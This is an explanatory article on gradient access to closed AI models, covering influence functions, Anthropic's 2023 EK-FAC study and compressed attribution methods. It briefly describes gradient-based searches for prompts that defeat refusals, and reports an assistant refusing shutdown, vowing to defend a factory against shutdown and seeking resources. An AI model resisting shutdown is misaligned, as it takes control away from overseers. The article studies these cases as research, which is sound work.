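# Gradient Access to Frontier AI Models: Tracing Behavior to Training Data, Searching for Failures, and Protecting the Weights

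## Gradients and who can compute them on a closed model

In machine learning, a gradient lists, for each number inside a model, how fast the model's error would rise or fall if that number changed slightly. Training a neural network means repeatedly computing gradients and using them to adjust those numbers, so the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day) compute gradients constantly. Outside researchers could also use gradients to trace a worrying answer back to the training documents behind it, search for prompts that make a model fail, or control which parts of a model learn from which data.

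Anyone with enough hardware can compute gradients on an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, because Meta lets people download it. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are closed. Each company keeps its models on its own servers and sells access to the outputs through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send prompts and receive answers. An outsider can get gradients from a closed model only with the company's cooperation.

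### Weights, loss and backpropagation

A model's weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers that determine what it computes. A frontier model has many billions of them, but one is enough to show how training works.

A model that multiplies its input by a single weight, w = 2, predicts 6 when given the input 3. Suppose the correct answer in the training example is 9. The loss is a number measuring how far the output is from a chosen target. A common choice is the squared difference, here (6 − 9)² = 9. If the weight increases by 0.001 to 2.001, the prediction becomes 6.003 and the loss falls by about 0.018 to 8.982. Dividing the change in loss by the change in weight gives about −18, which approximates the gradient. Calculus gives the exact value directly, as 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18.

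The minus sign means that the loss falls as the weight rises, so training raises the weight. The increase is the size of the gradient times a small step size, called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2.18, the new prediction is 6.54 and the new loss is about 6.05.

Language models work the same way on text, which they process as tokens (words or pieces of words). Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which a model may split into "com", "put" and "ation". The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, passes these embeddings through many layers of weights, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability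 of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69.

Nudging billions of weights one at a time would take billions of runs. Backpropagation gets all the rates from one run forward and one pass back. To see how, add a second weight, v, after the first, so that the prediction is v × (w × input), and set v to 1. Going forward, the input 3 becomes a middle value of 6 and then a prediction of 6. Going backward:

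- The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (6 − 9) = −6 for each unit of the prediction.
- Multiplying by the middle value, 6, gives the gradient for v, which is −36.
- Multiplying −6 by v instead carries the rate back to the middle value, where it is still −6.
- Multiplying that by the input, 3, gives the gradient for w, which is −18 as before.

Every factor in these products except the starting rate is a weight, the input, or an activation (a value the model computed along the way). Someone who sees only the final output has neither the weights nor the activations, so they cannot run the backward pass.

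### Which gradient each task needs

The backward pass can also continue to the input. Multiplying the −6 at the middle value by the weight w, rather than by the input, gives −12, the rate at which the loss changes as the input changes. This is an input gradient, while −36 and −18 are parameter gradients. In a language model, researchers compute input gradients for the embeddings, because tokens come from a fixed vocabulary and can't be changed by small amounts.

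Parameter gradients also come in two kinds, per-example and averaged. Suppose the one-weight model has a second training example, with input 1 and target 1. At w = 2 it predicts 2, so the loss is 1 and the gradient is 2 × (2 − 1) × 1 = 2. Lowering the weight would reduce the loss on this example, while raising it would reduce the loss on the first, whose gradient is −18. Training normally averages the gradients over a batch of examples before updating the weights. The average here is −8, and the weight moves up to 2.08, which improves the first prediction and makes the second a little worse. The average doesn't show that the two gradients have opposite signs, since gradients of −9 and −7 would also average −8.

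Training-data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior, needs per-example parameter gradients. A researcher computes one gradient for the training document and one for the answer under study, then compares them. Failure search needs input gradients. The researcher keeps the weights fixed, chooses a target output that the model should refuse to produce, and uses the gradient to find which prompt tokens are worth changing. Gradient routing needs parameter gradients during training. It masks some of them so that chosen data changes only chosen weights, and the researcher must apply the mask before averaging the gradients across examples. Being able to read gradients is therefore of little use for routing, which requires control of the training run.

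### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adopts terms from software testing that most later writers also use. Black-box access lets a person send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as activations or the probabilities the model assigns to each word. White-box access covers everything, including weights, activations, gradients and the freedom to train the model further.

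They also defined a level just short of full white-box access, called de facto white-box access. The researcher can run any analysis on the model, but only indirectly, through an arrangement that prevents copying the weights. In their comparison of techniques, gradient-based attacks are possible with de facto white-box access but not with black-box or ordinary grey-box access. Copying the parameters is the only item on their list that requires full white-box access. So a company could in principle allow gradient work without handing over the model, provided that the gradients do not reveal the weights.

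Attribution also requires access to the training data. Casper and colleagues class this as "outside-the-box" access, which none of the other levels includes. A researcher with all of a model's weights but none of its training documents therefore cannot trace an answer to the documents that influenced it.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model on new data, is hard to place on this scale. Casper and colleagues exclude it from grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, and gradients and fine-tuning with a custom loss function as white-box access. The second classification fits commercial services better, because a customer can already fine-tune a closed model without seeing any gradients.

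### What a fine-tuning customer gets back

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer only has to build a dataset of prompts and desired answers, upload it, create a job and evaluate the resulting model. Once the job is created, OpenAI's servers predict, measure the loss, run the backward pass, average the gradients and update the weights, as in the one-weight example above but at a much larger scale.

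Very little of this reaches the customer. According to OpenAI's *Jobs* reference page, a job returns the name of the tuned model and a set of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular points in training. The customer can query the checkpoints but not download them. Each comes with its step number and the loss and token accuracy (the share of tokens predicted correctly) on the training data and any validation data, but no gradient. Customers can choose the batch size, the number of passes over the data and a multiplier on the learning rate. They can also choose whether the model learns from example answers, from preferences, or by reinforcement, where a grader scores what the model writes. The grader gives them some influence over what training rewards, but the interface doesn't let them write their own loss function or mask a gradient.

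Google's service is similar. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the tuned model stays on Google's servers, checkpoints are optional, and the reported metrics are loss, token accuracy and the number of tokens predicted. The customer also picks an "adapter size", which influences how many weights the job trains. An adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to the model. Training uses parameter gradients to update the adapter and leaves Gemini's original weights unchanged. Even if Google returned those gradients, they would cover only the adapter's weights, which are far fewer than the full model's.

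A customer could still learn something about gradients from their effects. In the one-weight example, training on the first example alone moves the weight to 2.18 and raises the loss on the second example from 1 to about 1.39. To a first approximation, the rise is the learning rate times the product of the two gradients with the sign reversed, or 0.36. A customer could therefore roughly compare the gradients of two texts by measuring the model's loss on one before and after a very small amount of training on the other. But this requires a separate training job for each example, with an update rule that the company chooses. It also doesn't help with failure search, which needs the input gradient at every token of every prompt it tries.

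Even fine-tuning is becoming harder to buy from OpenAI. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it. On July 2 it cut off those that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on January 6, 2027 the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs. Tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, which will happen on January 14, 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Google, by contrast, made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Neither company lists gradients as a product in its documentation.

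### What researchers have asked for

Bucknall and Trager, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, wrote the early white paper on what access outside researchers need. They wanted to know how little access would be enough for each kind of safety research. They sorted access into five groups: sampling outputs, fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying them, and background information such as training data. They list gradients under inspection, separately from weights and activations, and describe gradient access as seeing the gradient of a chosen loss on a given input without applying the update.

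That definition covers gradients with respect to the weights. The taxonomy has no separate entry for input gradients, which failure search depends on. A company that based an access agreement on the taxonomy could grant "gradients" without including the ones needed to test for failures.

Bucknall and Trager coded 66 safety papers published since 2020 by the kinds of access researchers used, and interviewed 12 researchers. They concluded that research on robustness, meaning how well a system holds up under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, depends heavily on fine-tuning and on inspecting gradients. But only seven of the 66 papers were about robustness, compared with 25 on interpretability (explaining how a model works inside), 19 on alignment and 15 on evaluation. The search started with publications from five organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and then added papers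 that cited them. Seven papers found this way show that some robustness work uses gradients, but they are a weak basis for estimating how much of it would.

The count probably understates demand as well. Seven interviewees, all based mainly in academia, described access as a major factor in which projects they take up, and projects that are never started produce no papers to count. However, the interviews gave no sign of unmet demand for gradients in particular. The standard interpretability methods that researchers saw emerging centered on activations, and one interviewee said that "all the techniques are based on activations."

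Bucknall and Trager left gradients out of their recommendations for a research API. Their core features were better information about the model, the raw scores behind each output token, control over sampling, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. They excluded inspecting and modifying the model's internals because such access is sensitive and the methods that use it were immature. Their recommendations were still ambitious for the time. In their survey of commercial APIs, current to August 10, 2023, only OpenAI offered fine-tuning as standard, and only for its base GPT-3 models. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered gradients or a custom loss.

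Later requests were for more access, but not all of them included gradients. Casper and colleagues argued for white-box audits partly on the ground that gradients allow stronger attacks. A later forum post, *AI labs can boost external safety research*, makes more modest requests and does not mention gradients. It lists early access, fine-tuning, models without safety training or filters, output probabilities and activations.

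Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commit to giving the teams that evaluate their models for systemic risk adequate access, including "as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits" and other technical details. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model derives its probabilities.) The commitment also covers independent outside evaluators, subject to security measures. Its value depends on what "appropriate" means, and Charnock and colleagues complain that the code never specifies this. Their proposal has three levels of access, and only the third includes gradients. They suggest that level when a model has a step change in capabilities, when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation, or when privacy-preserving tools can support it. They match it to the code's category of "more innovative" practice, which places it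 beyond today's state of the art.

Both documents are about evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities or other systemic risks. Neither gives academics a right to per-example gradients for tracing a model's behavior to its training data.

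## Estimating how much one training document influenced an answer

To attribute an answer to a training document, researchers ask how much more likely the model would be to give that answer if the training data had contained one more copy of the document. A developer could find out by training the model again with the extra copy, but testing every document this way would take millions of training runs. Influence functions instead estimate the result from the finished model's gradients. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to see whether single data points had an outsized effect on an analysis, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to deep learning.

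### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the weights that give the lowest average loss over N documents. The average gradient at those weights is zero, since otherwise a small step could lower the loss further. Suppose we then add ε times one document's loss to that average, where ε is a small number. Setting ε to 1/N adds one copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N removes one.

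The added term has a gradient of its own, so the lowest point shifts by some amount Δ. As the weights move by Δ, the average gradient changes by about H × Δ. Here H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, which records how fast the gradient for each weight changes as each weight changes. At the new lowest point the two gradients cancel:

H × Δ + ε × (document's gradient) ≈ 0

Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × (document's gradient)

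H⁻¹, the inverse of H, is the matrix that undoes multiplication by H. For a model with a single weight, multiplying by H⁻¹ means dividing by the curvature.

For the one-weight model, the estimate is close to the result of retraining. The model's two training examples were input 3 with target 9, and input 1 with target 1. The average loss is lowest at w = 2.8, where the curvature is 10. Suppose a third example has input 1 and target 4. Its gradient at w = 2.8 is 2 × (2.8 − 4) × 1 = −2.4. With ε = 1/2, the formula predicts that w will rise by 0.5 × 2.4 / 10 = 0.12, to 2.92. Training on all three examples gives 2.91.

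What remains is to turn the shift in the weights into a change in the answer. The researcher computes the gradient of the loss on the whole answer, given the prompt. Multiplying this gradient by the shift, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the change in the answer's loss. A lower loss means a more probable answer, so the minus sign disappears when the researcher asks about the log-probability instead. Per unit of ε:

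influence = (answer's gradient) · H⁻¹ · (document's gradient)

The answer's gradient shows which weights the answer depends on, and the document's gradient shows which weights training on the document would change and in which direction. The inverse curvature converts the document's gradient into an actual change in the weights, accounting for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each one.

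A positive score means that adding the document makes the answer more likely and removing it makes the answer less likely. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same convention. A score that measures the effect on the answer's loss would have the opposite sign, so the meaning of the sign depends on which quantity a paper reports.

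### How curvature changes the ranking

Leaving out H⁻¹ and taking the plain dot product of the two gradients takes less compute, but it can rank documents in the wrong order. Suppose a model has two weights that don't interact, with a curvature of 10 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The answer's gradient is (2, 1).

| Document | Gradient | Plain dot product | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 2×3 + 1×0 = 6 | 6/10 + 0/0.5 = 0.6 |
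| B | (1, 2) | 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 | 2/10 + 2/0.5 = 4.2 |

Document A has the larger dot product because both A and the answer have large gradients for the first weight. But the rest of the training data strongly constrains that weight, so A moves it by only 0.3 per unit of ε. The second weight is only weakly constrained, so B moves it by 4. Document B therefore has seven times the influence of A, although its dot product is smaller.

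Inverting H was easy here because it contained only two numbers. A real curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 52 billion weights, that makes about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, so the matrix is far too large to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix by using LiSSA, a method that approximates the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient in small steps. LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every new answer. Before 2023, the largest models on which anyone had run influence functions were image models with 300 million weights.

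The derivation also assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss. Large neural networks have many equally good settings of the weights, and developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. In those conditions H may have no inverse, or may have negative curvature in some directions. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) therefore redefines what influence functions estimate. The new target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), describes the result of training the finished model to fit the document better, with penalties for changing its outputs on the training data and for moving its weights.

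The formula for the PBRF replaces H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian (G), which treats the model's outputs as if they changed linearly with the weights. G never has negative curvature, and the formula adds a small positive number, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so the resulting matrix always has an inverse. However, the score estimates only a document's effect on a model that has almost finished learning, so it can miss a document that mattered because it changed the course of training early on.

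### EK-FAC, step by step

Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic made the calculation practical for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They used Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (EK-FAC), which other researchers had developed to speed up training. EK-FAC stores an approximation of the matrix G in pieces that are easy to invert and never builds the full matrix.

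The first step treats each layer of the model separately by setting to zero every entry of G that links weights in different layers. This leaves one block per layer, and each block can be inverted separately.

The blocks are still too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries. The second step uses the fact that backpropagation computes each weight's gradient by multiplying the activation entering at that weight by the rate at which the loss changes with the output that weight feeds into. An earlier method, K-FAC, summarizes these two factors in separate matrices. Matrix A holds the average product of every pair of input activations, and matrix S holds the average product of every pair of output rates. K-FAC then approximates each entry of the block as an entry of A times an entry of S, which makes the approximated block a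 Kronecker product of the two matrices. The approximation would be exact if the activations and the output rates were statistically independent. It needs two million numbers instead of a trillion, and inverting the block only requires inverting A and S, which are each 1,000 by 1,000.

To compute the output rates, the researcher runs the model on training text, draws each next token at random from the model's predicted probabilities, and backpropagates as if that token were correct. For language models, averaging over these gradients gives G. Using the real next tokens, as ordinary training does, would give a different matrix with less favorable properties.

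The third step, the eigenvalue correction, reduces the error from assuming independence. A and S each have eigenvectors, which are directions along which the matrix only stretches or shrinks. Combining the two sets gives a million directions for the layer's million weights. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction by multiplying a number from A by a number from S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along each one by averaging the squares of the sampled gradients' components in that direction. Inverting the block then works as it did in the two-weight example, with one division per direction. The directions can still be wrong. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) points out that the correction only rescales them, so the model still omits any coupling between directions.

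A language model layer applies the same weights to every token in a text, so the text's gradient is a sum over its tokens. Grosse and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating A and S as if the tokens were independent of each other, then using the true summed gradients to measure the corrected curvatures.

The fourth step is damping. Without it, a direction with almost no curvature would turn a tiny gradient into a huge score. Grosse and colleagues set the damping for each layer to a tenth of the layer's average curvature, which is 0.525 in the two-weight example. Document A's score falls from 0.6 to 0.57, and B's falls from 4.2 to 2.14. B still ranks first, but its score is now less than four times A's, down from seven times.

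EK-FAC takes a lot of memory. For the layer with a million weights, it stores about three million numbers, and it needs even more per weight when a layer's inputs and outputs differ greatly in number. Grosse and colleagues saved memory on their largest model by splitting A and S into two smaller blocks each. When they tested this kind of split on their smallest model, the scores changed only slightly.

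Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute, but a researcher only has to do it once for each model. For each answer, the researcher then multiplies the answer's gradient by the approximate inverse and takes the dot product of the result with the gradient of every candidate document. Because the researcher applies the inverse to the answer's gradient instead of each document's, one multiplication is enough for millions of documents.

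### How Anthropic searched the training data

Grosse and colleagues studied four language models with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Anthropic had built them for research, and they were separate from the models behind its Claude assistant. All four were pretrained models, which had learned to predict text but had not been fine-tuned into assistants.

The scores covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a transformer's weights. Grosse and colleagues treated all other weights as fixed, including those in the embeddings and in the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. They therefore expected to miss some influence.

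With EK-FAC in place, calculating a gradient for each candidate document took the most compute. Doing this for the whole pretraining corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, and the researchers would have had to repeat it for every answer. They first tried filtering the documents with TF-IDF, a standard search technique that scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the 10,000 best matches for each answer and computed influence only for those. But this filter removes documents that are related to the answer only in meaning, which were the ones they most wanted to find.

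So Grosse and colleagues searched unfiltered text instead. A document's gradient doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with, so they could compute it once and use it for a whole batch of answers. This requires holding all the answers' gradients in memory, and each is as large as the part of the model under study. They compressed these gradients by approximating each layer's gradient with a matrix of rank 32, which is a sum of 32 matrices, each a column multiplied by a row. For the layer with a million weights, this takes 64,000 numbers. The compression had a negligible effect on the scores. Grosse (2023) put the batch size at about 50 in a December talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*.

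Grosse and colleagues used the TF-IDF results to help decide how many sequences to scan. From the distribution of scores, they estimated that for most queries, about 5 million random sequences would include ten as influential as the top ten from the TF-IDF filter. They scanned at least 10 million sequences, each 512 tokens long. This was a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed sequences more influential than the ones they reported.

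### How they checked the scores

Grosse and colleagues compared their influence scores with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). They considered retraining a language model with and without a document too expensive and a poor match for what influence functions estimate. On small networks for regression and image recognition, they could compute the PBRF accurately, and they measured how well the scores for 500 training examples correlated with it. For the 810-million-weight language model, they approximated the PBRF with many training steps and used five queries.

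EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both matched it better than the plain dot product did. The researchers also searched 100,000 sequences for texts that influenced the completion "the Consumer Price Index" after a prompt about how inflation is measured. Of the top 50 sequences from EK-FAC, 36 contained a relevant keyword, compared with 10 of the top 50 from the dot product, whose top-ranked sequence was a glossary of terms about damaged cars.

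These checks support using EK-FAC to compute the PBRF, but they don't show that the PBRF predicts what retraining would do, a question Grosse and colleagues left open. They also didn't repeat the comparison on the 52-billion-weight model, which produced their most striking results. Later researchers have disagreed about how accurate the method is. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that it performed poorly in most of their tests.

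### What they found

The clearest pattern was that the influential texts were more abstractly related to the answer in larger models. In one query, an early version of Anthropic's assistant was asked whether it agreed to be shut down. It replied "I do not consent to being shut down" and said that it enjoyed living and learning. For the 810-million-weight model, the most influential texts had little in common with the answer beyond phrases such as "continue existing", and one was about Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-weight model, the most influential text was a passage from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* in which the computer Hal seems lonely and asks the crew to stay. The second described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert who meets a snake.

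Other queries followed the same pattern. For a school arithmetic problem about selling clips, the smallest model's influential texts included a legal dispute over clips on an elevator cable, while the largest model's included worked solutions to other math problems. For simple facts, however, even the smallest model's most influential texts often contained the information needed to answer.

The effect extended across languages. Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown exchange and a question about the composition of water into Korean and Turkish, then measured how much the ten most influential English texts for each original query affected the translated answers. The influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. Grosse said in his talk that in the largest model it was as strong as for the English original.

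The researchers also tested whether the models copied their answers from training texts. An influence score of 1 means that adding one copy of a text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Across eight queries on the largest model, no text reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1. Still, in the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1 percent of texts accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. To check that the method could detect copying, the researchers ran six queries with famous passages such as the Gettysburg Address, and each time the top texts contained the passage. They found no clear cases of copying in ordinary assistant answers, though they could not rule out subtler memorization.

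### Role-play or planning

The shutdown answer matters for safety because it has at least two possible explanations. The model may have imitated stories about machines that want to survive, or it may have worked out that shutdown would stop it from reaching some goal. Grosse and colleagues examined two similar answers. In one, the assistant planned to make paperclips until it ran out of resources and to defend the factory against attempts to shut it down. In the other, it said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources. For the largest model, nearly all the top texts for these two answers were articles about catastrophic risks from AI, many of which discussed the "paperclip maximizer", a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make paperclips.

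This favors imitation, at a fairly abstract level, since the researchers found no near-identical sentences in the training data. They called it only weak evidence against planning, because if a model had learned to plan from a very large number of texts, each would have a small influence and none would appear at the top of the list.

The answers came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models studied, which were only pretrained. The scores therefore help explain how a model becomes able to give such an answer, but not why the assistant gave that answer instead of another. In his talk, Grosse said he ultimately wanted to understand fine-tuning, because if a model ever began to scheme against its developers, the likely cause would be an unintended effect of fine-tuning.

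When choosing examples to display, the researchers excluded texts whose influence came almost entirely from a handful of tokens. These texts often looked irrelevant, and the researchers could not tell whether they reflected errors or real influence. In several cases, the displayed example was second, third or fourth on the list. For some queries, they also published longer lists with summaries by paid workers, who found most of the top texts relevant.

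### Word order, and a prediction that held up

The most surprising result was that, for the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington", the influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether this was a coincidence in the data, Grosse and colleagues made up a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote training texts about it and computed the influence each would have.

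Rewording a text made little difference as long as the name came last, but putting the name first sharply reduced the text's influence. The remaining influence came from the name alone, since deleting the words about the presidency didn't change the score. Order also mattered for translation. When the researchers took influential texts with English followed by Mandarin and swapped the two languages, the texts' influence on an English-to-Mandarin translation usually fell by a factor of ten or more.

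They suggested that this happens because a model's lower layers represent the words it has already read, while its upper layers prepare its prediction of the next word. Training on a text with the name first would then change different weights from the ones the model needs to produce the name as an answer. They warned that real training might overcome this through processes not captured by influence functions.

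Soon afterward, according to Grosse's talk, another group of researchers tested the idea by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts stated in one order. They found that the model did no better than chance when asked in the other order, a result now known as the reversal curse. Influence scores had predicted the outcome of a training experiment, but this is one case and concerns a general pattern, so it is weak evidence of how accurately the method ranks individual documents.

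### Influence studies since 2023

The four models are small and old by current standards. No AI laboratory appears to have published an influence study of this kind on a newer frontier model. Other researchers have applied influence functions to narrower subjects. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies them to grammar and cites work on reasoning and factual recall.

EK-FAC is still commonly used. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) computes influence scores with Kronfluence, a public software package for EK-FAC. ASTRA, a newer technique, starts from EK-FAC and refines the result with further iterations. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that ASTRA's gain in accuracy over EK-FAC was particularly large on a small image classifier.

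Outsiders have done this kind of work where a developer publishes everything they need. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026), Glenn Matlin and others at Georgia Tech studied OLMo3-7B, a model from the nonprofit Ai2 with open weights and training data. Using a related method that compresses the gradients first, they found that social reasoning and scientific reasoning drew on different kinds of web text. When they made the model unlearn topics with high scores for social reasoning, such as literature, its performance on a social reasoning test fell more than when they removed random text from the same topics.

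### What an outsider would need

Repeating the 2023 study on a closed model would require three things from the company, all for the same checkpoint:

- **Gradients.** These are the per-example parameter gradients of the answers and the candidate texts. Taking them only from the last layer, as many earlier studies did, would not be enough. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly across the layers on average, and that the middle layers held the most abstract connections.
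- **Curvature statistics.** These are the matrices A and S for each layer and the corrected curvatures. Computing them takes activations and backward passes on a sample of training text, but the company could do this once and reuse the results for every query.
- **The training text.** The 2023 search covered at least 10 million sequences for each query, and the researcher has to be able to read the top results.

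Sending the gradients to the researcher would be impractical. A single uncompressed gradient for the 52-billion-weight model contains tens of billions of numbers, and the study needed one for each of 10 million texts. Even inside Anthropic, reading stored gradients from disk would have been slower than computing them again. Either the comparison has to run where the model is hosted, or the gradients have to be much smaller.

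An outsider with gradients and curvature statistics could run tests similar to the word-order experiment without seeing any training data, because Grosse and colleagues wrote the texts for that experiment themselves. Such tests could show what kinds of text would make a model more likely to refuse shutdown, but not which training documents actually did so.

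## Compressing gradients to search a whole training corpus

A gradient has one number for every weight, so one gradient of a model with a trillion weights takes about 2 terabytes at two bytes per number. Gradients for a billion documents would take 2 billion terabytes. Grosse and colleagues recomputed the document gradients for every batch of answers instead of storing them. Several groups have since compressed each document's gradient once and kept the small version, which they can compare with any answer later.

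### How random projection works

The usual way to compress a gradient is random projection, which replaces a long list of numbers with a short one. To get each number in the short list, the researcher gives every number in the long list a random plus or minus sign and adds them all up. The researcher uses the same signs for every gradient. (Some versions multiply by random decimals instead.)

The two-weight model from the last section shows why gradients can still be compared after compression. The answer's gradient was (2, 1), document A's was (3, 0) and document B's was (1, 2). The answer's gradient had a dot product of 6 with A's and 4 with B's.

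| Signs | Answer | A | B | Answer × A | Answer × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| +, − | 1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Average | | | | 6 | 4 |

Flipping both signs in a row gives the same products, so these two rows cover every case. The scores in each row are wrong, and the first row scores the two documents equally, but the average of the two rows is exactly right. When the researcher multiplies two sums, each number and its counterpart either both have their signs flipped or both keep them, so their product is unchanged. Products of mismatched numbers are as likely to change sign as not, so they cancel on average.

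Averaging more random sums gives a closer estimate of the true dot product. The typical error is about the product of the two gradients' lengths divided by the square root of the number of sums. With 65,536 sums, the typical error is 1/256, or about 0.4 percent, of the product of the lengths, however many weights the model has. But the largest error tends to grow with the number of documents. Among a billion unrelated documents, it would be about six times the typical error, so an influential document has to score above roughly 2 percent of the product of the lengths to stand out.

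### What each method keeps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up how much the loss on an answer fell each time training used a given document. TracIn approximates this total by multiplying the learning rate at each saved checkpoint by the dot product of the document's gradient and the answer's gradient, then summing over the checkpoints. This requires one gradient per document per checkpoint, and the gradients can be projected. TracIn leaves out curvature and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It also gives credit to duplicated documents, whereas an influence function may score each copy near zero because removing one copy changes little.

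Using many checkpoints takes a lot of computation, and Isonuma and Titov (2024) note in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* that researchers often use only the last one. An earlier checkpoint may work better. Pruthi and colleagues found that, for a small digit-recognition network, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did, because gradients shrink once the loss has flattened.

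*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) restores curvature with little compute. It treats the whole gradient as one list, projects it, and estimates the curvature from the projected gradients. If each projected gradient has 10,000 numbers, the curvature matrix has only 100 million entries, and a computer can invert it directly. TRAK also combines scores from several separately trained models, which takes too much compute for a frontier model.

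TRAK discards whatever its random sums fail to capture. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that this projection can add significant error, and that with too few random sums TRAK may not reliably find the influential documents. The paper's formal results cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes most language models.

The projection also takes a lot of computation, because reducing a trillion numbers to 65,536 requires about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ random signs. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) reduced this computation with LoGra, a method developed as a step toward crediting or paying the people whose data trains a model. LoGra projects the two factors of a layer's gradient, the input activations and the output rates, before multiplying them. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it might reduce each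 factor to 32 numbers, and their product is a 32-by-32 table. This takes 64,000 random numbers instead of about a billion, and the computer never has to build the layer's million-entry gradient. LoGra stores all 1,024 numbers in the table for each layer and document.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a method built at Google DeepMind. TrackStar groups the layers into 16 blocks and stores 4,096 numbers for each, or 65,536 per document. Before projecting, it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size, so that a few weights with large gradients don't dominate. It then applies a curvature correction and rescales every gradient to length 1. Rescaling discards the gradient's size, so the score measures how well a document's gradient lines up with the answer's but no longer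 predicts how far the answer's probability would move.

Questions written from one template have similar gradients, so without an adjustment, many of the documents TrackStar ranks highest merely resemble the template. Chang and colleagues therefore added curvature from the questions to TrackStar's curvature correction, alongside curvature from the training text, which reduces the weight of what the questions have in common.

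*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) is the most compact of these designs. It approximates LoGra's table as one column multiplied by one row, so a 32-by-32 table takes 32 + 32 = 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The approximation loses information, but the storage it saves can be used for a larger projection. Li and colleagues found that, for a given amount of storage, a large table in this rank-one form gave better results than a smaller table stored more precisely. LoRIF also saves memory by keeping only the strongest directions of curvature.

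Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on OLMo-3-7B using the tail-patch score from the TrackStar paper. The score is the increase in the answer's probability after the finished model trains for one more step on a retrieved text. With the same projection as LoGra, LoRIF needed a twentieth of the storage and answered 1,000 queries in 36 seconds instead of 13 minutes, but it scored 0.50 percentage points compared with LoGra's 0.55. With a larger projection, LoRIF scored 0.99 and used 40 percent of LoGra's storage.

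Compressed methods are still less accurate than EK-FAC on full-size document gradients. On the small model GPT-2, Li and colleagues measured how well each method's scores predicted the behavior of models retrained on parts of the data. EK-FAC's correlation was 0.39, LoRIF's best was 0.34, LoGra's was 0.31, TrackStar's was 0.26, and that of the plain dot product of projected gradients was 0.06. But EK-FAC took 20 hours to answer 487 queries, while LoRIF took less than five minutes.

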